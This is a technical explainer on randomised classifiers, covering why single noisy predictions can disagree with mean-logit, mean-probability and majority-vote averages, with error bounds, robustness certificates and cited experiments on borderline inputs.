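# Borderline inputs in randomised classifiers: why single predictions can disagree with the average

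## What a randomised classifier is and what counts as its prediction

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a written report, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers are deterministic, so the same input always gets the same label. A randomised classifier draws fresh random numbers every time it runs, so it can give the same input different labels on different runs. Engineers sometimes add the randomness on purpose, mainly to make a network harder to fool or to gauge how uncertain its predictions are. Sometimes it comes from the hardware or from the way a language model produces text. On most inputs the randomness does not change the label, but when two classes score nearly alike, a classifier can be right on average and still wrong in a large share of its runs.

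Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, define a randomised classifier as a function f(x, Θ), where x is the input, Θ is a random vector with a known distribution, and the output is a score for each class. For a fixed sample θ of Θ, f(x, θ) is an ordinary deterministic classifier, and one run with one such sample is called a draw.

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, describe the same object as a map from an input to a probability distribution over labels, which answers a query by sampling one label. A deterministic classifier is the special case where all the probability is on a single label. We can get this distribution from f(x, Θ) by recording how often each class has the top score across draws. Doing so discards the sizes of the scores, which matters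 when someone asks for the average prediction.

A neural network's raw scores, called logits, can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results over all classes. A higher logit always gives a higher probability, so within one draw the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

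The gap is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of a rival class in one draw. If it is negative, the rival scores higher than the correct class. With two classes, the softmax probability of the correct class is 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), so a gap of zero gives one half and a gap of 2.1 gives about 0.89. With more classes there is one gap per rival, and the draw is correct only if all of them are positive. Usually one rival causes most of the errors. This is the runner-up, the rival with the highest average score (or with the second most votes, where a procedure counts votes). A third class can still win an occasional draw, so a positive gap to the runner-up does not guarantee a correct label.

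### Where the randomness comes from

Noise can enter a classifier through its input, its weights or the activations between its layers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that classifies many copies of an image, each with independent Gaussian noise added. A Bayesian neural network learns a distribution over its weights and samples a new set for each run. *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2021) introduces WCA-Net, a network built to resist attacks, which adds Gaussian noise to the activations just before the final layer. Dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random, is another source of noise when engineers leave it on at run time.

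Other classifiers pick a whole model at random. The Gibbs classifier of learning theory, which *On PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Random Forests* (2018) defines, draws one model from a weighted collection for each input and returns that model's label. Hardware can also add unintended noise. Analog chips store a network's weights as electrical conductances, and *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) describes how thermal and flicker noise give a conductance a different value at each evaluation. Language models usually generate text by sampling, with a "temperature" setting that controls how random the sampling is, so a language model used as a classifier can return different labels for the same input.

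Some classifiers look random even though they make no random draws. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers and found that some labels changed when they varied only the running conditions, such as the number of texts processed together, the numerical precision or the device. Repeating a run under identical conditions gave exactly the same logits, so these classifiers are deterministic, but their users do not see all the settings. Changes that affected only the arithmetic moved labels only where the two leading classes were nearly tied, which is also where fresh noise changes labels. In some models, changes in padding (the filler that brings texts to a common length) shifted the position assigned to each word, which amounts to a different input, and these changes moved labels across a wide range of confidence.

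### Four things called the prediction

When the output varies from run to run, "the prediction" needs a definition. At least four are in use:

- A single draw: the class with the highest logit in one run.
- The mean-logit prediction: average each class's logit over the noise, then take the highest.
- The mean-probability prediction: apply softmax within each draw, average the resulting probabilities, then take the highest.
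- The majority vote: the class that single draws return most often. The probability that a draw returns a given class is that class's vote share.

"Majority" is used loosely here, since with ten classes 30 per cent of the vote may be enough to win. Leblanc and Germain (2025) use a stricter definition in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, where a vote is wrong if at least half of the voting weight falls on wrong labels. If the correct class gets 40 per cent and two rivals get 30 per cent each, the vote is right by the usual definition but wrong by theirs.

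Averaging logits and averaging probabilities are easy to confuse because they always pick the same class on a single draw and can differ only over several. *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) shows that averaging logits picks the same class as taking the geometric mean of the softmax probabilities, whereas averaging probabilities uses the arithmetic mean. A class's geometric mean falls sharply if even one draw gives it a near-zero probability. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) compares the methods on CREMA-D, a dataset of actors expressing emotions, using ensembles of two to eight models. Averaging logits gave the highest accuracy at every size and averaging raw probabilities the lowest; rescaling each model's confidence before averaging the probabilities closed part of the gap. The two averages are computed the same way for repeated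 noisy runs of one network, but the ranking may not carry over, because those ensembles combine separately trained networks for different kinds of input.

All three averages are defined over infinitely many draws. Nobody can compute them exactly for a deep network, so in practice people average S draws. Däubener and Fischer stress that the estimated prediction is therefore itself a random variable, so two people who each average ten draws of the same input may get different labels. In their tests on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, one network with random weights scored 79.2 per cent with one draw per image and 85.7 per cent with 100. A dropout network on CIFAR10, another image set, improved only from 92.1 to 92.7 per cent. Cohen and colleagues estimate the vote by counting labels over a finite number of noisy copies and applying a statistical test. If the leading label is not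 far enough ahead, their procedure abstains and returns no label. A single draw's prediction can be observed directly, but estimating the chance that it is wrong requires many draws.

Published systems differ in which of these they use as the prediction, even under the same name. In Cohen and colleagues' randomised smoothing, the smoothed classifier is by definition the majority vote of a base classifier over Gaussian noise on the input. Däubener and Fischer instead average the outputs (logits or probabilities, depending on whether softmax counts as part of f). They note in a footnote that an earlier version of randomised smoothing also averaged outputs, but that their theorems do not apply directly to Cohen and colleagues' version, which takes a vote instead. WCA-Net uses one draw by default. Eustratiadis and colleagues tested averaging the logits of ten draws as a separate experiment, and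 it did worse under attack. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) still uses the majority vote, with noise on both the input and the weights.

A guarantee for one kind of prediction may not hold for another. Classical PAC-Bayes learning theory bounds the Gibbs risk, which is the error rate of a model drawn at random. Leblanc and Germain object that many users need one fixed answer, such as a patient who must receive a single, consistent breast cancer diagnosis. By their definition, the vote is wrong on an input only if at least half of the weight is wrong there. A random draw is therefore wrong at least half the time on any input where the vote is wrong, so the vote's error rate is at most twice the Gibbs risk. But no multiple of the vote's error rate bounds the Gibbs risk. If 49 per cent of draws were wrong on every input, the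 Gibbs risk would be 49 per cent even though the vote never erred.

### Five draws of one input

A small invented case shows how this happens on one input. A two-class classifier runs five times on the same photograph and produces these results:

| Draw | Gap | Probability of the correct class | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.1 | 0.89 | correct |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.43 | wrong |
| 3 | +0.9 | 0.71 | correct |
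| 4 | −0.4 | 0.40 | wrong |
| 5 | +1.2 | 0.77 | correct |

The mean gap is +0.7, so the mean-logit prediction is correct. The mean probability of the correct class is 0.64 and the vote is three to two, so the other two averages are also correct. But two of the five labels are wrong, and a user who ran the classifier once could easily have got a wrong label.

The standard deviation of these five gaps is about 1.06, which is larger than their mean. An input is borderline when its mean gap is small relative to the standard deviation of the gap, as it is here. If the mean gap were 7 with the same standard deviation, a draw would have to fall more than six standard deviations below the mean to give a wrong label. There is no sharp cutoff for borderline inputs, but in the two-class case, if the gap follows a bell curve, the ratio of its mean to its standard deviation determines the chance of a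 wrong label. Five draws give only a rough estimate of that ratio.

A flip is a draw whose label differs from the label the stated average gives, and the flip probability is the chance that one draw on a given input is a flip. The average has to be stated because different averages can give different labels. Kasa and colleagues instead use "flip" for a label that differs between two sets of running conditions.

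A flip is a disagreement with the average, and it is an error only if it also disagrees with the true class. In the example, flips and errors coincide because the average is correct. If the photograph's label were wrong and the rival class were the true one, every gap would change sign and the mean would be −0.7. Draws 2 and 4 would still be flips, but they would be the only correct answers. Taking more draws would make the average steadier but would not correct it.

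In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) had a language model look for signs of four kinds of vulnerability in UK police incident logs, running it five times on each passage at a temperature of 0.7. They counted a passage as strong evidence if at least three of the five runs labelled it that way and no more than one run found nothing. When they checked a sample by hand, they confirmed all 29 strong labels for homelessness but rejected or downgraded 18 of 34 for substance misuse. The model tended to treat a single instance of drug use as a lasting problem, and it confused alcohol with illegal drugs. Such mistakes recur from run to run, so agreement between runs is poor evidence against them.

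Predictions can also flip between runs with little effect on overall accuracy, because a change from right to wrong on one question can cancel a change from wrong to right on another. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) reports that when language models repeated a multiple-choice benchmark ten times, each model's overall accuracy hardly changed, but models with almost identical accuracy differed widely in how consistently they answered a given question.

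### Perturbations and certificates

Much of the research on randomised classifiers comes from computer security. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, usually too small for a person to notice, that an attacker designs to make the classifier return a wrong label. The attacker does not control the noise in a randomised classifier's next draw, so Pinot and colleagues define the attacker's aim as maximising the probability of a wrong label.

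A certificate is a proof that a given prediction cannot change under any perturbation up to a certain size, called the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues' certificate applies to the majority vote, and its radius grows with the winning class's lead in vote share. It does not guarantee the result of any single draw.

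## How overlapping outputs turn into a probability of a wrong label

Suppose that on one photograph the logit of the correct class averages 3, the logit of the only other class averages 2, and each has a standard deviation of 1 across draws. If both follow bell curves, the two curves share about 62 per cent of their area. Each draw produces both logits together, and the classifier picks the class with the higher one. The chance of a wrong label therefore depends on how the two logits vary jointly, which the overlap does not measure.

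### The two-class formula

Let m be the mean of the gap and s its standard deviation. The mean gap is the difference between the mean logits, here 1. The spread depends on the standard deviations σ_y and σ_r of the correct and rival logits, and on their correlation ρ, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely they rise and fall together:

s² = σ_y² + σ_r² − 2ρσ_yσ_r

Noise that raises both logits by the same amount doesn't change the gap between them, so positive correlation makes s smaller. Under negative correlation, the rival class's logit tends to rise when the correct class's logit falls, which makes s larger.

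Now assume that the gap follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. A draw is wrong when the gap is below zero, and zero lies m/s standard deviations below the mean. If Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, then

probability of a wrong label = Φ(−m/s)

For the photograph above, three values of the correlation give:

| Correlation ρ | s | m/s | Probability of a wrong label |
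|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 1.58 | 0.057 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| −0.5 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

The two bell curves are identical in every row, yet the error probability varies fivefold. At a correlation of 1 no draw would be wrong, and at −1 about 31 per cent would be. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone used the same formula in the 1920s to model how people compare two things, such as weights, when their impression of each varies from trial to trial.

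For some networks the Gaussian assumption holds exactly. Eustratiadis and colleagues derive the formula for a two-class version of WCA-Net, which computes a single score wᵀ(f(x) + z) + b and takes the label from its sign. The vector f(x) holds the activations before the final layer, w and b are that layer's weights and offset, and z is Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ. Since the score is linear in z, it is Gaussian with variance wᵀΣw. When each class has its own weight vector, the gap has variance (w_y − w_r)ᵀΣ(w_y − w_r) by the same algebra. Both logits use the same noisy activations, so they are usually correlated, and s can't be calculated from their separate spreads alone.

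The probability of a wrong label depends only on m/s, the mean logit gap divided by its standard deviation. Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies both m and s by ten, so this probability doesn't change. But a gap of 1 becomes a gap of 10, which raises the softmax probability from 0.73 to 0.99995. One very confident draw is therefore weak evidence that the label is stable. A large s doesn't by itself make a wrong label likely, because m can be large too. Eustratiadis and colleagues train WCA-Net in a way that rewards noise variance, yet it scored 93.2 per cent on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, against 93.3 per cent for the same network without noise. This suggests that m/s stayed large on most images.

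If m is negative, the average is wrong and the probability of a wrong label, Φ(−m/s), is above one half. The flip probability is the probability that a single prediction disagrees with the average. It equals Φ(−|m|/s) whether m is positive or negative, so with two classes and a Gaussian gap it never exceeds one half.

The five invented draws described earlier have a mean gap of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 1.06, so the formula gives an error probability of about 0.25. Two of the five labels were wrong, which is consistent with that estimate, because a classifier that is wrong a quarter of the time will make two or more errors in five draws more than a third of the time.

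### Several rivals

With more than two classes, let m_j and s_j be the mean and standard deviation of the gap to rival j. The probability that at least one rival wins cannot be lower than the probability for the most dangerous rival, and it cannot be higher than the sum over all of them:

largest Φ(−m_j/s_j) ≤ probability of a wrong label ≤ sum of Φ(−m_j/s_j) over all rivals

The upper limit is called the union bound. It overstates the error because it counts a draw twice if two rivals both beat the correct class.

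The two limits are often close. With ten classes, if one rival has m/s = 1 and the other eight have m/s = 3, the first contributes 0.159 and the other eight together contribute 0.011. The probability of a wrong label therefore lies between 0.159 and 0.170, and the runner-up alone gives a good approximation. The tail of a Gaussian falls so quickly that a modest difference in m/s can make one rival account for most of the total.

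The approximation fails when many rivals are about equally close. If all nine have m/s = 1, counting only the runner-up gives a 0.16 probability of a wrong label, while the union bound gives 1.43, which is uninformative because it exceeds 1. If the ten logits vary independently with equal spread, the true probability is about 0.52. The majority vote is still right, because the correct class gets 48 per cent of the draws and each rival gets only about 6 per cent.

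Treating the nine gaps as independent would give 0.79, which is also wrong. Every gap contains the logit of the correct class, so a draw in which that logit is low tends to make all the gaps small, and errors tend to occur on the same draws. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) gives the exact probability of a correct label for a linear classifier whose input receives Gaussian noise. It is a single value of the multivariate Gaussian distribution function, with one dimension per rival and a covariance matrix that describes how the gaps vary together. According to the paper, no simpler exact expression exists in general. The function splits into a product of one-dimensional terms only when the gaps are uncorrelated.

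The class most likely to beat the correct one in a single draw may not be the runner-up by mean logit. Suppose the runner-up trails the correct class by 1 on average, with s = 0.5, and a third class trails by 2, with s = 2. The runner-up beats the correct class in 2 per cent of draws, while the third class does so in 16 per cent. The most likely class to beat the correct one is the one with the smallest m_j/s_j, its mean gap from the correct class divided by the standard deviation of that gap.

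### Without the Gaussian assumption

Gaussian noise at the input of a deep network passes through many nonlinear layers, and the gap that comes out need not be Gaussian. There are cases where it should be nearly so. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* extends its formula to other kinds of noise, provided that the classifier is linear, the input has very many coordinates and the noise on each is independent, with no few coordinates dominating the sum. Where nobody can justify such conditions, the mean and standard deviation still limit the error through Cantelli's inequality. For any distribution with m > 0,

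probability of a wrong label ≤ s²/(s² + m²)

To prove the inequality, let D = m − gap, which has mean 0 and variance s². If the gap is zero or less, then D ≥ m, so (D + t)² ≥ (m + t)² for any t ≥ 0. Since (D + t)² is non-negative and has mean s² + t², the probability of this is at most (s² + t²)/(m + t)² by Markov's inequality. Choosing t = s²/m minimises this bound, giving s²/(s² + m²).

| m/s | Gaussian error probability | Cantelli limit |
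|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.10 |

The first row is the photograph with uncorrelated logits. A distribution with the same mean and variance can come as close as we like to the limit of 0.67. If the gap is just below zero in two thirds of draws and 3 in the remaining third, its mean is about 1 and its variance about 2, as for the photograph, and most draws are wrong although the mean gap is positive. Skewed gaps like this one make the mean-logit prediction and the majority vote disagree. With two classes, Cantelli's inequality rules out such a disagreement when m exceeds s.

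Without an assumption about the shape of the output distribution, m/s must be larger than the Gaussian formula requires, and the gap widens as the allowed error probability falls. To guarantee an error probability below 1 per cent, m/s must be about 2.3 under the Gaussian formula and about 10 under Cantelli's inequality.

### Certificates built on a mean margin

*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) uses inequalities of this type to certify language models used as text classifiers. It randomises the prompt by varying its layout, or by inserting invisible characters, markup and typing errors, without changing its meaning for a human reader. The model is deterministic once the prompt is fixed, so each altered prompt counts as one random draw.

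They divide the gap to each rival class by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, which gives a distance from the decision boundary. Their margin is the smallest of these distances. Under noise, the mean margin equals the clean margin plus the mean shift, which need not be zero, so running the model once on a clean prompt does not reveal the mean margin. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the average under noise differed from the clean value for a large share of internal features.

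The theorem says that the model labels a noisy version of the prompt correctly with probability at least 1 − φ if

clean margin + mean shift > ξ

where φ is the failure rate the user will tolerate and ξ is a threshold that comes from one of two standard inequalities, whichever is lower. Hoeffding's inequality uses only c, the largest shift the noise can cause, and Bernstein's also uses the variance of the shift. The theorem computes the mean and variance as if the noise were uniform over a bounded box. It allows real noise to be different, and to depend on the prompt, under two conditions. The chance of noise falling outside the box must be below φ. Inside the box, no region may hold more than a fixed multiple of the probability that the uniform distribution would give it, and a larger multiple means a higher threshold.

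At the failure rate used, φ = 0.1, the Hoeffding version is stricter than necessary. Its threshold is at least 2.1c. The mean shift cannot exceed c, so any prompt that meets the threshold has a clean margin above 1.1c, and no noise inside the box can change its label. Comparing the clean margin with c would certify more prompts. Bernstein's threshold is even higher at this failure rate, so the variance in the theorem makes no difference.

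Zhou and colleagues note that Chebyshev's or Cantelli's inequality can replace these two and makes real use of the spread. If the mean and standard deviation are those of the actual noise, Cantelli's inequality certifies a failure rate of at most 10 per cent once the mean margin reaches 3 standard deviations. Chebyshev's inequality requires 3.2, because it also counts deviations in the harmless direction, and a Gaussian margin would require only 1.3. For tasks with several classes, Zhou and colleagues certify each rival class separately and add up the failure rates, which is the union bound again.

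The experiments covered three open models and nine classification tasks in which the first word-piece the model generates gives the label. The results include only task-model combinations with at least 70 per cent accuracy on clean prompts and an accuracy loss of more than 1 per cent under noise, so the certified shares below come from cases already known to be sensitive. All accuracies are balanced, meaning each class counts equally. Each task used 200 examples, with 200 noisy versions of each. The table gives the average percentage of test examples that received a certificate.

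| Model | Change to the prompt | Hoeffding | Chebyshev | Chebyshev after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | layout | 0 | 7.9 | 17.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | layout | 3.9 | 8.9 | 36.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | layout | 0 | 9.4 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | text | 4.8 | 20.7 | 29.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | text | 2.7 | 8.8 | 13.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | text | 12.4 | 32.4 | 63.8 |

The correction in the last column uses a linear regression to predict how far noise has shifted each logit, then subtracts the prediction. This moves the mean gap back towards its clean value and usually reduces the spread, and both changes improve m/s. However, it also lowered average accuracy on clean prompts by 1 to 16 per cent, depending on the model and the kind of noise.

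In tests by Zhou and colleagues, accuracy on noisy versions of certified examples stayed above the guaranteed 90 per cent. For every task and model with certified examples, it was at least 98 per cent before the correction and at least 91.9 per cent after it. But they estimated the box from half of each example's noisy versions and tested on the other half, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. The method also needs the true label whenever there are more than two classes.

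A missing certificate is weak evidence that a label is wrong. When Qwen answered science questions with noisy text, only 1.4 per cent of examples received a Chebyshev certificate, yet accuracy on the uncertified examples was 97.5 per cent. The guarantees for new examples are even looser, because they must also allow for the small number of examples used to estimate the certified share. The highest guarantee was 70.2 per cent, for Qwen choosing story titles after the correction, where the measured accuracy was 100 per cent.

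### From one input to a data set

So far m and s have described a single input. To find the share of flips in a whole data set we need to know how many inputs lie near a tie. For each input, let g be the difference between its two highest mean logits. With two classes this is |m|. Let p(g) be the density of these values across the data set, so that p(0) measures how crowded the region next to a tie is. If every input has the same s and a Gaussian gap, and only the runner-up matters, then

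expected share of flips = ∫ p(g) Φ(−g/s) dg, for g from 0 to infinity

When s is small, Φ(−g/s) is almost zero beyond a few multiples of s, and p(g) hardly changes over that short range. We can then replace p(g) by p(0) and substitute x = g/s. The integral of Φ(−x) from zero to infinity is 1/√(2π), about 0.4, so

expected share of flips ≈ s · p(0)/√(2π)

If the values of g in a data set are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so that p(0) = 0.1, and s = 0.5, the law predicts flips in 2 per cent of draws. Half of these flips come from inputs with g below 0.25, which make up 2.5 per cent of the data, and 98 per cent come from inputs with g below 1, which make up 10 per cent.

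Reducing the noise lowers the share of flips across a data set much less than it lowers the flip probability of a typical input. For an input with m = 1, halving s from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the flip probability from 2.3 per cent to 0.003 per cent. Across the data set, it only halves the share of flips, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, because some inputs are still close enough to a tie to flip. If a data set has no inputs near a tie, p(0) is zero and flips almost vanish once s is small enough.

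The shape of the noise also matters far less to the average error than to the error on a single input. If the noise has mean zero and the same distribution on every input near a tie, the constant 0.4 becomes half the average absolute size of the noise, measured in standard deviations, which is at most 0.5. The error averaged over a smooth spread of inputs can therefore be at most a quarter higher than with Gaussian noise, whereas Cantelli's inequality allows nearly three times the Gaussian error on the photograph.

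Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026) independently derive the same law from a different problem in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, which studies how a classifier's error falls during training. A one-layer teacher network with fixed weights labels random Gaussian inputs by its highest logit, and a student network of the same form trains on those labels, with fresh examples at every step. When the inputs have very many dimensions, the student's logits, after rescaling, behave like the teacher's logits plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on each class. The student mislabels an input when this noise changes which class has the highest logit, so the teacher corresponds to the average and the student to a single draw.

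For small σ, they find an error of σ · p(0)/√π, where p is now the density of the difference between the teacher's two highest logits. Independent noise of size σ on both logits gives this difference a standard deviation of s = √2 · σ, so their result becomes s · p(0)/√(2π), as above. They also show that errors in which a third class wins but the runner-up does not overtake the original top class shrink with the square of σ, because they require three classes to be nearly tied. It is therefore enough to consider the top two classes when σ is small.

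With two classes, the exact error in this model is arctan(σ)/π, where σ is the noise in the gap divided by the spread of gaps across inputs. The law is close to this only when the noise is small. At σ = 0.1, the exact error is 3.17 per cent and the law gives 3.18 per cent. At σ = 1, the exact error is 25 per cent and the law gives 32 per cent.

In simulations with 3 to 100 classes, the error agreed with the prediction late in training, when σ had become small. Agreement came later with more classes, because the highest logits are then closer together and the approximation requires smaller noise. In a three-class run, Kühn and colleagues also measured the difference between the teacher's top two logits on inputs the student got wrong. The median difference shrank roughly in proportion to the noise, as expected if the errors come from borderline inputs.

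This evidence supports the arithmetic of the law more than its application to any working system. A trained student is deterministic, so running it twice on one input would give the same label. Its "noise" is a fixed mismatch with the teacher that looks random only across inputs. The theory also assumes Gaussian inputs and error-free labels. When Kühn and colleagues trained on real image labels, the error levelled off early, which they attribute to causes such as mislabelled examples and a model that cannot fit the data. A randomised classifier's error has a similar floor, set by the inputs on which its average output is wrong.

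The share of flips also differs from the loss of accuracy. With two classes and a signed mean gap m whose density is smooth through zero, noise turns right answers into wrong ones just above zero and about as many wrong answers into right ones just below it. These effects cancel to first order, so the change in accuracy shrinks with s², while the share of flips shrinks only with s. Däubener and Fischer's dropout network gained just 0.6 percentage points of accuracy when they averaged 100 draws instead of using one, which is compatible with a much larger share of labels flipping from draw to draw.

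## When the mean, the majority vote and a single draw name different classes

With two classes and a symmetric gap, such as a Gaussian one, the mean-logit prediction, the mean-probability prediction and the majority vote all pick the same class, so it doesn't matter which we measure flips against. They can disagree when the gap is skewed or when there is a third class. Whether a classifier is right on average can then depend on which of the three we use.

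### Why a symmetric gap gives one answer

Suppose there are two classes and the gap's distribution is symmetric about a positive mean m, with positive density around m.

The mean gap m is positive, so the mean-logit prediction is correct. Half of all draws have a gap above m, and some of the rest have a gap between 0 and m because the density just below m is positive. More than half of the draws therefore have a positive gap, so the majority vote is also correct.

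For the mean probability, let q(g) = 1/(1 + exp(−g)) be the softmax probability of the correct class when the gap is g. Pair each draw at m + u with its mirror image at m − u. In the first draw the wrong class gets 1 − q(m + u), which equals q(−m − u). Since −m − u is less than m − u, this is less than q(m − u), so

q(m + u) + q(m − u) > 1

Each pair averages more than one half, so the mean probability of the correct class is above one half too.

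The majority vote needs the condition on the density because symmetry alone is not enough. If the gap is −1 or +3 with equal probability, it is symmetric about 1, but the vote is tied. Even when the averages agree, a single draw can easily name a different class. With a Gaussian gap and m/s = 0.1, all three averages are correct, but 46 per cent of draws are wrong.

### Skewed gaps

If the gap is skewed, any one of the three averages can disagree with the other two. In these invented cases the mean gap is always positive, so the mean-logit prediction is correct.

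| Gap across draws | Mean gap | Mean probability of the correct class | Vote share of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 in 40%, −1 in 60% | +1.4 | 0.56 | 40% |
| +10 in 20%, −1 in 80% | +1.2 | 0.42 | 20% |
| +20 in 5%, +0.1 in 50%, −2 in 45% | +0.15 | 0.37 | 55% |

In the first row, only the vote is wrong. In the second, the vote and the mean probability are both wrong, so a robustness certificate for the vote would apply to the wrong label. In the third, only the mean probability is wrong.

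The averages differ in how much weight they give to a large gap. The mean logit uses its full size, so one draw in five can outweigh the other four. The vote uses only its sign. The mean probability lies in between. The softmax function levels off, so a gap of +10 adds hardly more than a gap of +5.

The flip probability then depends on which average the single prediction is compared with. In the first row, it is 60 per cent against the mean-logit prediction and 40 per cent against the majority vote. With two classes, it can exceed one half against the mean-logit prediction but never against the vote.

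*Linear Classifier Combination via Multiple Potential Functions* (2020) criticises the vote for ignoring how far an input lies from each classifier's decision boundary. *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) also criticises voting for losing this information, but notes that a vote is less sensitive to the output of any single network. Whether the lost information matters more than the lower sensitivity depends on whether a very large gap is good evidence for the class it favours. If we reverse every sign in the second row, one draw in five favours the wrong class by 10, and the mean-logit prediction is wrong while the vote is right.

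Some software limits the influence of extreme draws as a side effect. *ANDHRA Bandersnatch* (2024) combines the outputs of several heads of one network, and one of its rules multiplies their probabilities. Multiplication alone would pick the same class as the mean logit, but the formula adds a small constant ε to each probability before taking logarithms, which limits how much one output can count. If ε were 10⁻⁸, a gap of +40 would count as only about 18. With a gap of +40 in 4 per cent of draws and −1 in the rest, the mean logit would favour the correct class and the product with ε would not.

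The mean-probability prediction also depends on the scale of the logits, unlike the vote and the mean-logit prediction, which stay the same when every logit is multiplied by the same positive number. As the multiplier grows, each probability approaches 0 or 1, so the mean probability approaches the vote share. As it shrinks towards zero, the logits move into the range where q(g) is close to the straight line 1/2 + g/4, so the mean-probability prediction comes to match the mean-logit prediction. Doubling the logits in the first row lowers the mean probability from 0.56 to 0.47, and dividing those in the second by 2.5 raises it from 0.42 to 0.52, which reverses both predictions without changing the label of any draw.

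This may partly explain the CREMA-D results described earlier, where rescaling before averaging probabilities brought accuracy closer to that of averaged logits. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* used a separate temperature for each kind of input, chosen to minimise validation loss. Separate temperatures also change each model's relative influence on the average, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of scale.

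A high enough mean probability guarantees that the majority vote agrees with the mean. With two classes, a draw is wrong only if it gives the wrong class a probability of at least one half, so the share of wrong draws is at most twice the mean probability of the wrong class. If the correct class has a mean probability above 0.75, fewer than half of the draws can be wrong, whatever the shape of the noise. At 0.56, as in the first row, up to 88 per cent could be wrong. A large mean gap gives no similar guarantee by itself, because a few enormous gaps can produce any mean.

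### Three or more classes

With three classes, the averages can disagree even if every gap between two logits is Gaussian. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1 in every draw and the other two have logits of 0.9 + W and 0.9 − W, where W is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mean logits are 1, 0.9 and 0.9, so the mean-logit prediction is correct.

The first rival beats the correct class when W is above 0.1, and the second beats it when W is below −0.1. Each happens in 46 per cent of draws, and they never happen together, so the correct class gets 8 per cent of the votes and each rival gets 46 per cent. The correct class also has a lower mean probability, about 0.28 against 0.36 for each rival.

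The gap between the correct class and each rival is symmetric about a positive mean, so the two-class proof still applies to each pair. The correct class beats each rival in 54 per cent of draws. In voting theory such a candidate is a Condorcet winner, and a Condorcet winner can come last when voters name only their first choice. Here the correct class comes last because the noise always raises one rival as it lowers the other, so one of them is ahead in nearly every draw.

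Every single draw can be wrong even when the mean logits and mean probabilities both favour the correct class. Suppose the correct class always has a logit of 1, and a fair coin decides which of its two rivals has a logit of 1.2 and which has −5. Each rival then has a mean logit of −1.9. The correct class has a mean probability of 0.45, against 0.28 for each rival. But it comes second in every draw, so it never gets a vote. This cannot happen with two classes, because a class that has a lower logit than its only rival in every draw also has a lower mean logit and a lower mean probability.

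By the union bound, if the correct class's chances of losing to each rival add up to less than one half, it wins more than half of the draws, so the vote is correct. With Gaussian gaps and two rivals, this holds if m/s is above 0.67 for both. The threshold rises to 1.6 with nine rivals and 3.3 with 999. So when the gaps are Gaussian, the mean logit and the vote can disagree only on borderline inputs, but when there are many classes, an input can be further from a tie and still be at risk of disagreement.

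### Error rates over a data set

For each input, let w be the share of draws that misclassify it. The Gibbs risk R, the error rate of a single random draw, is the average of w over the data. The vote's error rate is at most 2R, because the vote can be wrong only where w is at least one half. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, point out that this bound is Markov's inequality applied to w.

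A majority vote can have nearly twice the error rate of a single draw. If slightly more than half of the draws are wrong on 60 per cent of inputs and none are wrong on the rest, a single draw errs about 30 per cent of the time and the vote errs 60 per cent of the time. The vote can also do far better than the factor-two bound guarantees. In the earlier example, 49 per cent of draws are wrong on every input and the vote never errs, but the bound only limits the vote's error rate to 98 per cent.

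Leblanc and Germain give an exact relation that covers both cases. Let a be the average share of wrong draws on inputs that the vote gets right, and b the average share on inputs that it gets wrong. If B is the vote's error rate, then R = bB + a(1 − B), and so

B = (R − a)/(b − a)

With R = 0.3, a = 0.25 and b = 0.5, the vote errs on 20 per cent of inputs. It reaches the factor-two bound in the worst case, when a = 0 and b = 0.5. Measuring a and b requires labels, because both depend on which inputs the vote gets wrong.

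The same relation holds for any fixed classifier with a different from b, including the mean-logit prediction, but the factor-two bound does not. Suppose that on every input the gap is −10 in 20 per cent of draws and +1 in the rest. The Gibbs risk is then 20 per cent, but the mean-logit prediction is always wrong.

The bound also applies to the mean-probability prediction if R is defined differently. Germain and colleagues let each voter return any score between −1 and 1 instead of a firm label, and define the Gibbs risk from these scores. With two classes, we can use the score 2q − 1, where q is the probability the voter gives to the correct class. R is then the average probability that draws give to the wrong class, and the mean-probability prediction has an error rate of at most 2R. This R can be very different from the error rate of single draws.

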